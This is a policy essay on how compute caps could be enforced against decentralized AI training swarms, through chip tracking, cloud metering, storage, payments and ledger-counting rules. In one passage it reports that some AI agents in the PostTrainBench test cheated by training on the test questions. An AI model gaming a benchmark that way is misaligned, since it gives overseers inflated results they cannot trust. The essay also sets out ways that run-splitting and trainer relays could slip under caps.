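The draft is inconsistent about the smallest clusters. Its main text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the expected time in an appendix is up to two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Covenant-72B's peers would be in that group, and their training rounds took only about three months. Early in the agreement, a similar swarm could finish training before all its peers were registered.

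The appendix also rates methods for finding clusters. Satellites can spot a data center with 10,000 chips but are no use for finding a single server. For a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, inspections and sales records help only somewhat. The appendix gives higher ratings to paying owners to hand over or relocate their chips, running sting operations and monitoring the black market.

Whistleblowers could help expose a training run of any size above the limit. The draft protects employees, contractors, suppliers and researchers who report violations, along with their families. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them and requires countries to offer them asylum. It doesn't offer money, on the grounds that this could look like paying citizens to betray their country. These protections would matter most for a closed group, because an investigator with the right hardware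 could join a permissionless swarm.

Local police can deal with an owner who refuses to register, but a country that won't enforce the rule is a much bigger problem. Other members could request a surprise inspection, but the United States and China would both have to agree, and each country would normally face at most 20 a year. That might be enough to check a few suspicious buildings, but not hundreds of small clusters. The next step is sanctions, and the draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Those measures are meant for a secret data center and make little sense against 17 servers in several countries.

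### Chip tracking in late 2026

The law is far from establishing a general register. The leading American proposal, the Chip Security Act, is meant to catch smuggling. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress was negotiating the act as part of the annual defense bill and that a final text was expected in December. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export, re-export or move within a foreign country.

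The mechanism could be a periodic audit or an electronic location check, among other options. The rule would not cover chips that never leave the United States, so it would exclude a run like Orion-100B, which used rented chips in five American data centers.

Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had worked with two colleagues to study five ways to check a chip's location. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks passed. GPS, video inspections, mailed-in evidence and inventory software did not meet the security requirement.

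In a ping-based check, a signal travels between the chip and a trusted server and back. Signals in optical fiber move at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away:

200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Network delays make the chip seem farther away than it is, so a ping gives only a maximum distance. Tavenner reports that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, pings always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in the ping method and recommends inspections as a follow-up.

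The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. Foster co-sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, and the company didn't comment, but the account is consistent with how simple the method is.

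Location checks would make a register more reliable, but they can't enforce a cap. A B200 in Ohio returns the same signal whether it is idle or training a forbidden model. For a chip to enforce a cap itself, it would need a meter that counts FLOP, and some researchers have proposed chips that stop at a preset total.

Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development. H100s already have counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can access them so easily that a dishonest owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years for it to spread widely, so 2032 would be an early date for wide adoption. Even then, each meter would cover only one chip, so someone would still have to find out which chips had worked on the same run and add up their totals.

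Owners of existing chips could install tracking through a software update. Owners can refuse updates, so Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the tracking with security patches. They expect this to work better against individuals than against governments.

### Cloud and rental companies

A cloud company can act much sooner. If a peer rents eight B200s for $50 an hour, the company can suspend the peer's account the same day. The company's billing records also show the chip type, the hours and the network traffic. Ansari rates using such records for monitoring as possible today, and customer identity checks as possible soon.

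One proposal that Ansari describes would have providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at some fraction of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Suppose the limit is 10^23 FLOP and the warning comes at a quarter of it. With B200s running at 30% of peak speed:

10^23 ÷ (0.3 × 2.25 × 10^15) ≈ 1.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 41,000 chip-hours

The warning would come after about 10,000 chip-hours, which cost around $64,000 at the same rental price. Hobbyists would rarely spend that much, but startups and research groups often would. Most of their work would be legal, so the warning should lead to a question rather than an automatic shutdown.

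A provider's count covers the compute that one customer uses at that company, but the peers in a swarm may rent from many companies or own their hardware. If providers pooled their counts, their customers would lose some privacy.

A customer whom one cloud company refuses can go to another, perhaps in a country with no such rules. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report very large clusters, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. A treaty could restrict chip sales to countries that won't supervise their cloud companies, but this would take years to have much effect.

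### Storage and coordination services

Covenant-72B's peers exchanged their pseudo-gradients through Cloudflare's R2 storage service, according to Lidin and colleagues. The organizers also kept the training text, already divided into tokens, in online storage. If Cloudflare had closed the peers' storage accounts, the swarm couldn't have completed another outer step.

This would have been an unusually precise way to stop a run. The peers' storage locations were public, so an authority could have given Cloudflare an exact list, and nobody would have needed to search other customers' files.

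Losing Cloudflare's storage probably wouldn't have ended the run for good. The peers would still have had the latest weights, and any large storage company could have handled the 2 GB messages. But changing provider takes time and cooperation, and each interruption gives some peers a reason to leave. If Cloudflare declined to act voluntarily, a court could order it to, but a storage company in a country without a cap might ignore the request.

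The validator is another control point, because the run stalls if nobody selects the updates. Its operator may be the organizer or a close collaborator, in which case an order to the operator has almost the same effect as an order to the organizer. If the validator's code is public, somebody else could start a replacement.

Other swarms don't have these weak points, and closing a storage account would not affect them. Hermes 4.3's nodes sent their updates directly to one another, and gossip-based training may have no central coordinator.

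### Reward payments

Most peers in a large swarm need to cover their costs. Twenty peers like those that trained Covenant-72B together spend $24,000 a day, at $50 an hour each. If their rewards stopped, many would probably leave within days.

The dispute between Covenant AI and Jacob Steeves showed that one investor's token sales can reduce a subnet's rewards. A regulator has less direct options, such as ordering cryptocurrency exchanges not to trade a subnet's token or prohibiting payments to a particular run. American courts may not uphold sanctions on the payment software itself, judging by the Tornado Cash ruling.

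Restricting Bittensor's currency would also hurt people with no connection to the training, because the network pays for many other tasks in it and thousands of people hold it as an investment. Restricting only one subnet's token would be fairer, but an exchange in another country could keep trading either one.

Payment controls also do little against people who aren't taking part for money. CrowdGPT appeals to volunteers, and early in the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis supplied 92% of the computing power itself.

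### Sites that host the weights

Covenant AI published its finished model and several earlier checkpoints on Hugging Face. A hosting site can take down a model whose training exceeded a cap, but by then the training is over. Removal makes the model harder to find but doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

Taking down a *base* model could delay the next run, because a new swarm would need another source for the starting weights. But removing a popular model such as DeepSeek-R1 would inconvenience ordinary users much more than the swarm, because a group planning a six-figure training run would surely find another copy. Other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, could also keep hosting the model.

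Hosting sites would be more useful if they had to ask developers for the parent model and FLOP total of any large new model before publishing it. This wouldn't stop anyone from training, but it would give ledger keepers two of the three entries they need for every developer who wants their model to be widely used.

### When nobody can switch it off

Every control point discussed so far depends on the swarm needing something from an identifiable party. Kryś and colleagues worry about a true peer-to-peer run, which wouldn't. Replacement machines could get the current model and instructions from any other peer, so an authority could shut down a dozen peers without stopping the run.

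They add that a similar network might also run the finished model. Governments currently have some control over even an open-weight model, because serving it to many people takes expensive hardware that is usually in large data centers. A peer-to-peer network that both trained and ran models would remove that control too.

Some of the people building these networks recognize that no single party can halt a model that a network trains collectively. Long (2024), the founder of Pluralis, calls this the "No-Off Problem" in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. Long still argues that decentralized training reduces the overall risk because it is more transparent than training inside a company and spreads access and control among more people.

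Covenant-72B partly supports the point about transparency. Outsiders could see the peers' accounts and download checkpoints during the run, which they can't do with a run at OpenAI or Anthropic. But seeing a dangerous run is only useful to a regulator if someone can then stop it. Shared control might not help much either, since peers who earn money from a run have a reason to vote to continue it.

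A common reply is that the largest runs will always need more chips than a swarm can gather unnoticed. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say fears of losing oversight are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity for a frontier model, and governments can track their chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Kryś and colleagues agree that low-communication methods don't reduce the compute needed, and they expect export controls on chips to stay relevant.

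This is a good argument about frontier models. The article mostly discusses distributed training, in which a company spreads a run over its own data centers, so the list of owners is short. It also assumes that smaller sites would need a lot of new fiber-optic cable between them, but newer methods have weakened that assumption. Transformer acknowledges that reinforcement learning could make oversight harder, because the chips exchange updates less often.

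Scarcity helps much less in enforcing a cap of 10^23 FLOP on continued training. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in about ten weeks, and far more than a dozen companies own that many. Enforcing a cap that low depends on finding small owners or persuading organizers, while enforcing one near the frontier can rely mainly on chip makers and the largest cloud companies.

Every large training swarm so far has had a control point. Covenant-72B relied on a company that ran it, a validator, a storage provider and a token that paid its peers, and acting against any one of these could have at least interrupted the run. Nous Research directed the training of Hermes 4.3 and could have ended it. If a cap had applied to these runs, an order to the organizer would probably have been enough to enforce it.

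## Choosing what the ledger should count

An authority can order a training run to stop only if the run's total in the ledger exceeds the cap, and that total depends on whose compute the ledger adds together. A hypothetical case makes the possible rules for adding compute easier to compare.

Suppose the cap is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A company trains a model with 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the weights. The next year, Swarm A adds 0.5 × 10^24. Its organizer publishes the result, shuts down the validator and leaves. A group of volunteers, Swarm B, then restarts the code from that checkpoint with nobody in charge and adds another 0.8 × 10^24.

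The amounts are realistic, since Covenant-72B's swarm at full strength would need about 71 days for the smaller addition and 114 for the larger. The leaderless restart is more speculative, because no large public run has worked that way.

### The same case under each rule

The table gives the ledger's entries in units of 10^24 FLOP, in the order company, Swarm A, Swarm B. The chip row is based on an assumed 160 chips per swarm.

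| The cap applies to | Release freezes the ledger | Release transfers it | Release resets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lineage | 3.0 | 3.0, 3.5, **4.3** | 3.0, 0.5, 0.8 |
| A run | 3.0 | 3.0, 3.5, **4.3** | 3.0, 0.5, 0.8 |
| A developer | 3.0 | 3.0, 3.5, **4.3** (nobody to name) | 3.0, 0.5, 0.8 (nobody to name) |
| A calendar year | 3.0, then nothing | 3.0, then 1.3 for both swarms | 3.0, then 0.5 and 0.8 |
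| A registered chip | At most 0.005 per swarm chip | The same | The same |

The ledger goes over the cap only if release transfers it. If release freezes the ledger, the swarms' compute is never added to it, and if release resets the ledger, each trainer stays well below the cap.

A rule that resets the count when weights are released should apply only when the trainer changes. In SparseLoCo, every peer gets a full copy of the new weights after each round, so if sharing weights with strangers counted as a release, a swarm could reset its own total every 20 minutes. Even if only public releases counted, a swarm could reset its total by publishing checkpoints during its run, and Covenant AI published several during its own.

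A cap on each training run and a cap on each developer's total compute give different results when a developer trains more than once. If the company had also trained an unrelated model with 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, its total of 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the developer cap, even though neither model exceeds the limit on its own.

With a yearly cap, the ledger keeper doesn't have to reconstruct a model's history, but a swarm could add 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP to the model every year without exceeding the cap.

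A cap on each chip would have to be far lower than a cap on a model, since a single B200 running at 30% of its peak speed would take about 190 years to perform 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Ansari describes a proposed design that could enforce a lower cap, using thousands of tiny circuits that count down a usage allowance and together take up less than 1% of an H100. This meter couldn't identify which model the chip is training, so it would limit legal work as much as illegal work. A register could add up the readings from every chip in a run, but in the invented case the total would fall below the model's cap if the register missed 23% of the swarms' compute.

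The ledger keeper also has to decide which descendants to add together. A lineage cap should count only the compute in a model's own line of descent. If both swarms had started from the company's release, instead of one continuing the other's work, the two finished models would have taken 3.5 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Both would be under the cap, even though the whole family had used 4.3 × 10^24. Counting the whole family would be a mistake, because 10,000 hobbyists who each spent 10^20 FLOP on fine-tuning would add 10^24 to a popular model's total.

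*Keep the Future Human* counts computation from further back in a model's history than most proposals do. It includes every computation that could have changed the model's output, such as the training of any teacher model. It excludes discarded trials if a human chose between them. The losing entries in the Teutonic-I contest would probably count under this rule, because a program picked the winners.

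### A breach with nobody to charge

With a transferred ledger, the model passes the cap when Swarm B has done 0.5 × 10^24 of its 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It is hard to say who broke the rule. The company supplied 70% of the final total but stayed within the cap and gave up control of the weights. Swarm A's organizer left behind a legal model and did everything practical to end the run. Swarm B's volunteers did the training that exceeded the cap, but none of them chose the total. If there were 20 equal peers, each supplied less than 1% of it.

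Holding whoever trained last responsible also makes the outcome depend on the order of training. If Swarm B had trained first, the total after its run would have been 3.8 × 10^24, and Swarm A's smaller addition would have pushed it over the cap.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes joint and several liability for harm done by the most dangerous AI systems, so that each responsible party can be held liable for all of the harm. Extending this to compute caps would ensure that someone could be held responsible when a cap is exceeded. In practice, that would usually be the company, because it can be found and has money, even though it followed the rules.

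Resetting the ledger avoids this problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends leaving out the compute behind any open resource that a developer gets for free, because records of where models come from are often inconsistent and because open models already give everybody a minimum level of capability with no effort. Stopping Swarm B wouldn't take the company's model away from anyone, so it makes sense to judge the swarm by what it adds.

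If releasing a model reset the count, a developer could release a half-trained model and then continue training it with a fresh count. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting the compute used for any model the same developer released within about six months before the new project. They also treat organizations in a formal partnership as one developer. Neither measure would catch unaffiliated developers who take turns training a model and releasing it for the next to continue. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that crowdsourced training needs more detailed standards.

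A reset ledger also needs a lower cap. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Swarm A would be at five times that limit and Swarm B at eight times. Swarm A would break the rule while its organizer was still there to receive an order. The lower cap would also restrict ordinary research much more, and 15 unconnected runs just under it could still add as much compute as the two swarms did.

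### Repairs to the lineage rule

Regulators who want to keep the full total could try to repair the lineage rule instead.

| Repair | What it assumes | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the releaser in advance for later training | Regulators can predict how much others will add | Every open-weight developer, even if nobody trains its model further |
| Make the publisher of each checkpoint answerable | Somebody publishes under a traceable name | Organizers, and people who upload copies |
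| Require protocols to keep their own meters | Peers report honestly and nobody removes the meter | Protocol authors, especially small projects |
| Record ranges instead of totals | Regulators agree which end of the range counts | Anyone who starts from a poorly documented model |
| Ignore additions below a minimum | Few groups will split a large run into small ones | Investigators, who have to look for split runs |

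A regulator could count later training against the developer that releases the weights, since release is the last moment when anybody controls them. Suppose it adds a reserve of a third of the original compute, the Commission's fraction. The company's 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP becomes 4.0 × 10^24, which is just allowed. The swarms would then use 1.3 × 10^24 against a reserve of 1.0 × 10^24, so they would still breach the limit. A bigger reserve would prohibit the release. The rule would also give developers a strong reason to keep their weights private, and it would come too late for models like DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are already public.

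If publishers were responsible, Swarm A's organizer would be responsible for a total of 3.5 × 10^24, and whoever uploaded Swarm B's model would be responsible for 4.3 × 10^24, even though that person might have done none of the training. The rule would also discourage organizers from publishing checkpoints during a run, which are the best evidence for identifying a parent model.

A protocol meter is more promising. After every round, the software could add the accepted work to a signed total stored with the weights, and stop training at the cap. Swarm B would start from a total of 3.5 × 10^24 and stop after adding 0.5 × 10^24. This would take little extra work for a protocol like Covenant-72B's, which already tracks its rounds and accepted peers. But anyone who can edit open-source code can delete the meter, so it would work best for organizers who want to comply. *Keep the Future Human*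 proposes starting with quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually requiring cryptographic proof of the totals. Such proofs are still far too slow for large runs.

Recording ranges would reflect the uncertainty more accurately but make the ledger harder to enforce. If every figure in the example could be off by 30%, the Commission's tolerance, the final total could be anywhere from 3.0 to 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The company's figure alone could be off by 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than either swarm contributed.

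The range also depends on what the company counted. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. If the company's 3.0 × 10^24 covers only the final run, the median ratio implies 6.6 × 10^24 for the whole project, which is well over the cap even without any compute from a swarm. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates but require an itemized report that justifies each one, so readers could at least see what is missing.

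A minimum size for recorded additions would spare hobbyists, but it has to be a fixed amount of compute. If the ledger ignored any addition smaller than a third of the model's existing total, it would omit both swarms (17% and 23%) and stay at 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. With a minimum of 10^22 FLOP, it would include both. About 130 runs just under that minimum could still add as much compute as the two swarms combined (1.3 × 10^24 FLOP) without being recorded, so the ledger should combine additions that belong to the same project, as in the Teutonic-I contest.

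The most workable arrangement is probably to *record* the total compute along the line of descent, as a range, and to *enforce* a lower cap on the compute each trainer adds. The recorded total helps regulators decide which models to examine. The cap covers only compute that the trainer controls and can plan, so no trainer has to answer for another's missing records. It leaves a loophole for relays, but only for groups willing to change trainers repeatedly.

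### Views on whether to count compute at all

Some critics think the whole exercise is misguided. The policy writer Dean Ball made an early version of this case in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024). He argued that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, but raising it exempts small models that are as capable as the large ones it used to cover. His example was that models with eight billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release in March 2023.

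Ball thinks decentralized training makes this worse, because evaders who know a rule's compute threshold know how small to make each piece of a run. A customer could split a run among several data centers so that each one's share is too small to require an identity check. Ball used "decentralized" mainly for training across several data centers, and didn't know whether it would work when different companies owned them. Covenant-72B has since been trained on hardware with many independent owners, but with far less compute than the 10^26 FLOP threshold Ball was criticizing.

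Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calling training compute the most suitable metric available for picking out models that deserve further scrutiny. A filter like this can be useful without measuring danger precisely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from the autumn of 2024, calls thresholds the best tool for keeping the burden of regulation low. These arguments support thresholds more strongly than caps, because a cap has to take effect before the training run ends.

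Much of the appeal of counting compute came from conditions that may not last. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could track the scarce chips and energy that pretraining needed, and the amount of compute roughly predicted what a new model could do. Continued training of open weights weakens both advantages, because it needs less hardware and much of the model's ability comes from compute that someone else used to pretrain it.

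Epoch AI and Transformer both wrote in 2025 that swarms were far from the frontier, which is a reason not to rush. A swarm would have to grow enormously before it could train a leading model, and it would probably recruit in public for most of that growth. Epoch AI adds that better algorithms and hardware should keep decentralized models from falling too far behind, so the delay helps mainly if governments use it to prepare.

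Barnett (2026) argues that waiting is risky because governments may not be able to recover the control they lose. The paper lists 15 ways this could happen and rates how reversible each is. It rates advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Nobody knows where the point of no return is for any of them. Barnett therefore recommends steps that cost relatively little now, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor what chips do.

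This is a good case for light precautions but a weaker one for burdensome precautions, because if nobody can identify the point of no return, no evidence could show that it is too early to act. Barnett also accepts that comprehensive monitoring matters less to governments that would settle for less assurance, for example from legal liability or company reports.

Milton Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance*, a working paper from July 2024, doubts that governments can control AI as a separate thing. Mueller finds no clear line between AI applications and the rest of the digital economy, and concludes that proposals to govern AI tend to be infeasible or to require an extraordinary centralization of power. The abstract of a related Mueller paper, posted by The Living Library, describes AI as "a general functionality of distributed computing". If that is right, controlling AI means controlling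 computing, and rules for particular applications are the better choice. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) raises similar doubts in response to Anthropic's view that the world should have the option of a global pause. It says such a pause is not viable.

Mueller's argument is strongest for home computers, and even Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong. It is less convincing for Covenant-72B, whose peers used servers with eight specialized chips that few people own for any other purpose. The argument becomes stronger as more training moves to gaming cards like those used for Pluralis-8B.

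People who build decentralized networks want to widen access to AI and make it less dependent on a few companies. If every large training run required registration, approval and legal help, established companies could comply much more easily than volunteer groups. Clark agrees that distributed training could shift the frontier from a few laboratories and cloud companies to a larger collective, but only if it catches up. He thinks distributed training may matter more for models that run on people's own devices.

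Many of these people have money at stake. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Jake Brukhman, 2026) presents decentralized networks as a third competitor to the United States and China. Brukhman founded CoinFund, a cryptocurrency investment firm that has backed companies in this field. Long founded Pluralis, and Covenant AI's subnets had their own tokens. Clark has the opposite interest because he co-founded Anthropic, which would lose some of its advantage if swarms succeeded. These interests are a reason to check their claims about growth against finished runs, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

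### How fast swarms are growing

In a July 2026 article, Brukhman describes decentralized networks as closing the gap faster than either country. The public runs of 2026 don't support this, because their growth fell well short of the earlier trend.

The growth rate matters a lot for high compute limits but hardly at all for low ones. At full strength, Covenant-72B's swarm would take about 39 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only two weeks to reach 10^23. Someone who mainly worries about frontier models can reasonably say there is time, but there is no time left for someone who wants to cap the continued training of open models. Epoch AI and Barnett could agree on every figure and still disagree about how urgent the problem is.

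### Whether small additions matter

Small additions of compute can change a model a great deal. Clark describes PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents try to improve four small open models. Each agent gets ten hours on a single H100 to raise a model's score on one benchmark. The best agent raised the average from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1%.

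Even at its peak 16-bit speed, the chip could do only this much in ten hours:

(989 × 10^12) × 36,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP

That is less than a two-thousandth of the 10^23 limit on post-training. Consilience 40B used about 8,000 times as much compute and did no better than guessing on MMLU. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Consilience started from random weights, but open weights let later trainers start, as the agents did, from models that have already learned a lot.

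The size of the gain is uncertain because some agents cheated by training on the test questions, and part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected format. The benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and health, not dangerous abilities, and the models had no more than four billion parameters.

The same pattern appears in larger models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering and did much better than other models in mathematics and programming. The paper cites estimates that post-training had by then grown from about 1% of a model's total training compute to 10 to 20%. An addition of that size is well below the one-third that the European Commission uses as a guide.

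A cap on continued training can therefore stop long runs that add a lot of general knowledge, but it will miss some short runs that teach a valuable skill, because they fall below any minimum regulators could realistically monitor.

### Rules for companies and tests of capability

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build frontier AI instead of individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. This avoids many counting problems. Regulators wouldn't have to decide whether to count a restarted run twice, or whether a model that keeps learning after its release is still in training. They also wouldn't have to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company would report at regular intervals on everything it was training or using.

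Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but courts already have ways to treat businesses under common control as one. Those wouldn't work on a swarm, because its peers have no common owner. The swarms' spending would also fall far below the limit. Training would cost about $1.7 million for Swarm A and about $2.7 million for Swarm B at the price of the servers that trained Covenant-72B.

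Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap. They write that if models well behind the frontier became dangerous, their approach would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they have no very good answer for what it would leave unaddressed. They warn that strict rules on using or possessing such models could threaten personal liberty. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help no matter who trained the model.

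Capability tests suit swarms better in one respect, because anyone with the weights can test a model without knowing its parent, compute or trainer, the three entries in the ledger. Scher and colleagues include tests in their draft alongside the compute limits. During a monitored run, the authority can ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. Outsiders could have tested Covenant-72B's published checkpoints in the same way, though they couldn't have ordered a pause.

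The tests are still weak. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to say what score should count as too dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a bad result brought legal duties, developers would have a reason not to look for one. A good result for an open-weight model also goes out of date quickly. PostTrainBench shows how much a model can change in ten hours, and a test of the published version doesn't cover the versions people will make from it.

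*Keep the Future Human* combines the two approaches. It sorts AI systems into tiers by how autonomous, general and capable they are, and adds a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on training in case the tiers miss something. The invented model, at 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be far below that cap, so its treatment would depend on the tests. Swarm B has nobody to arrange or pay for them, so a public body would have to run them.
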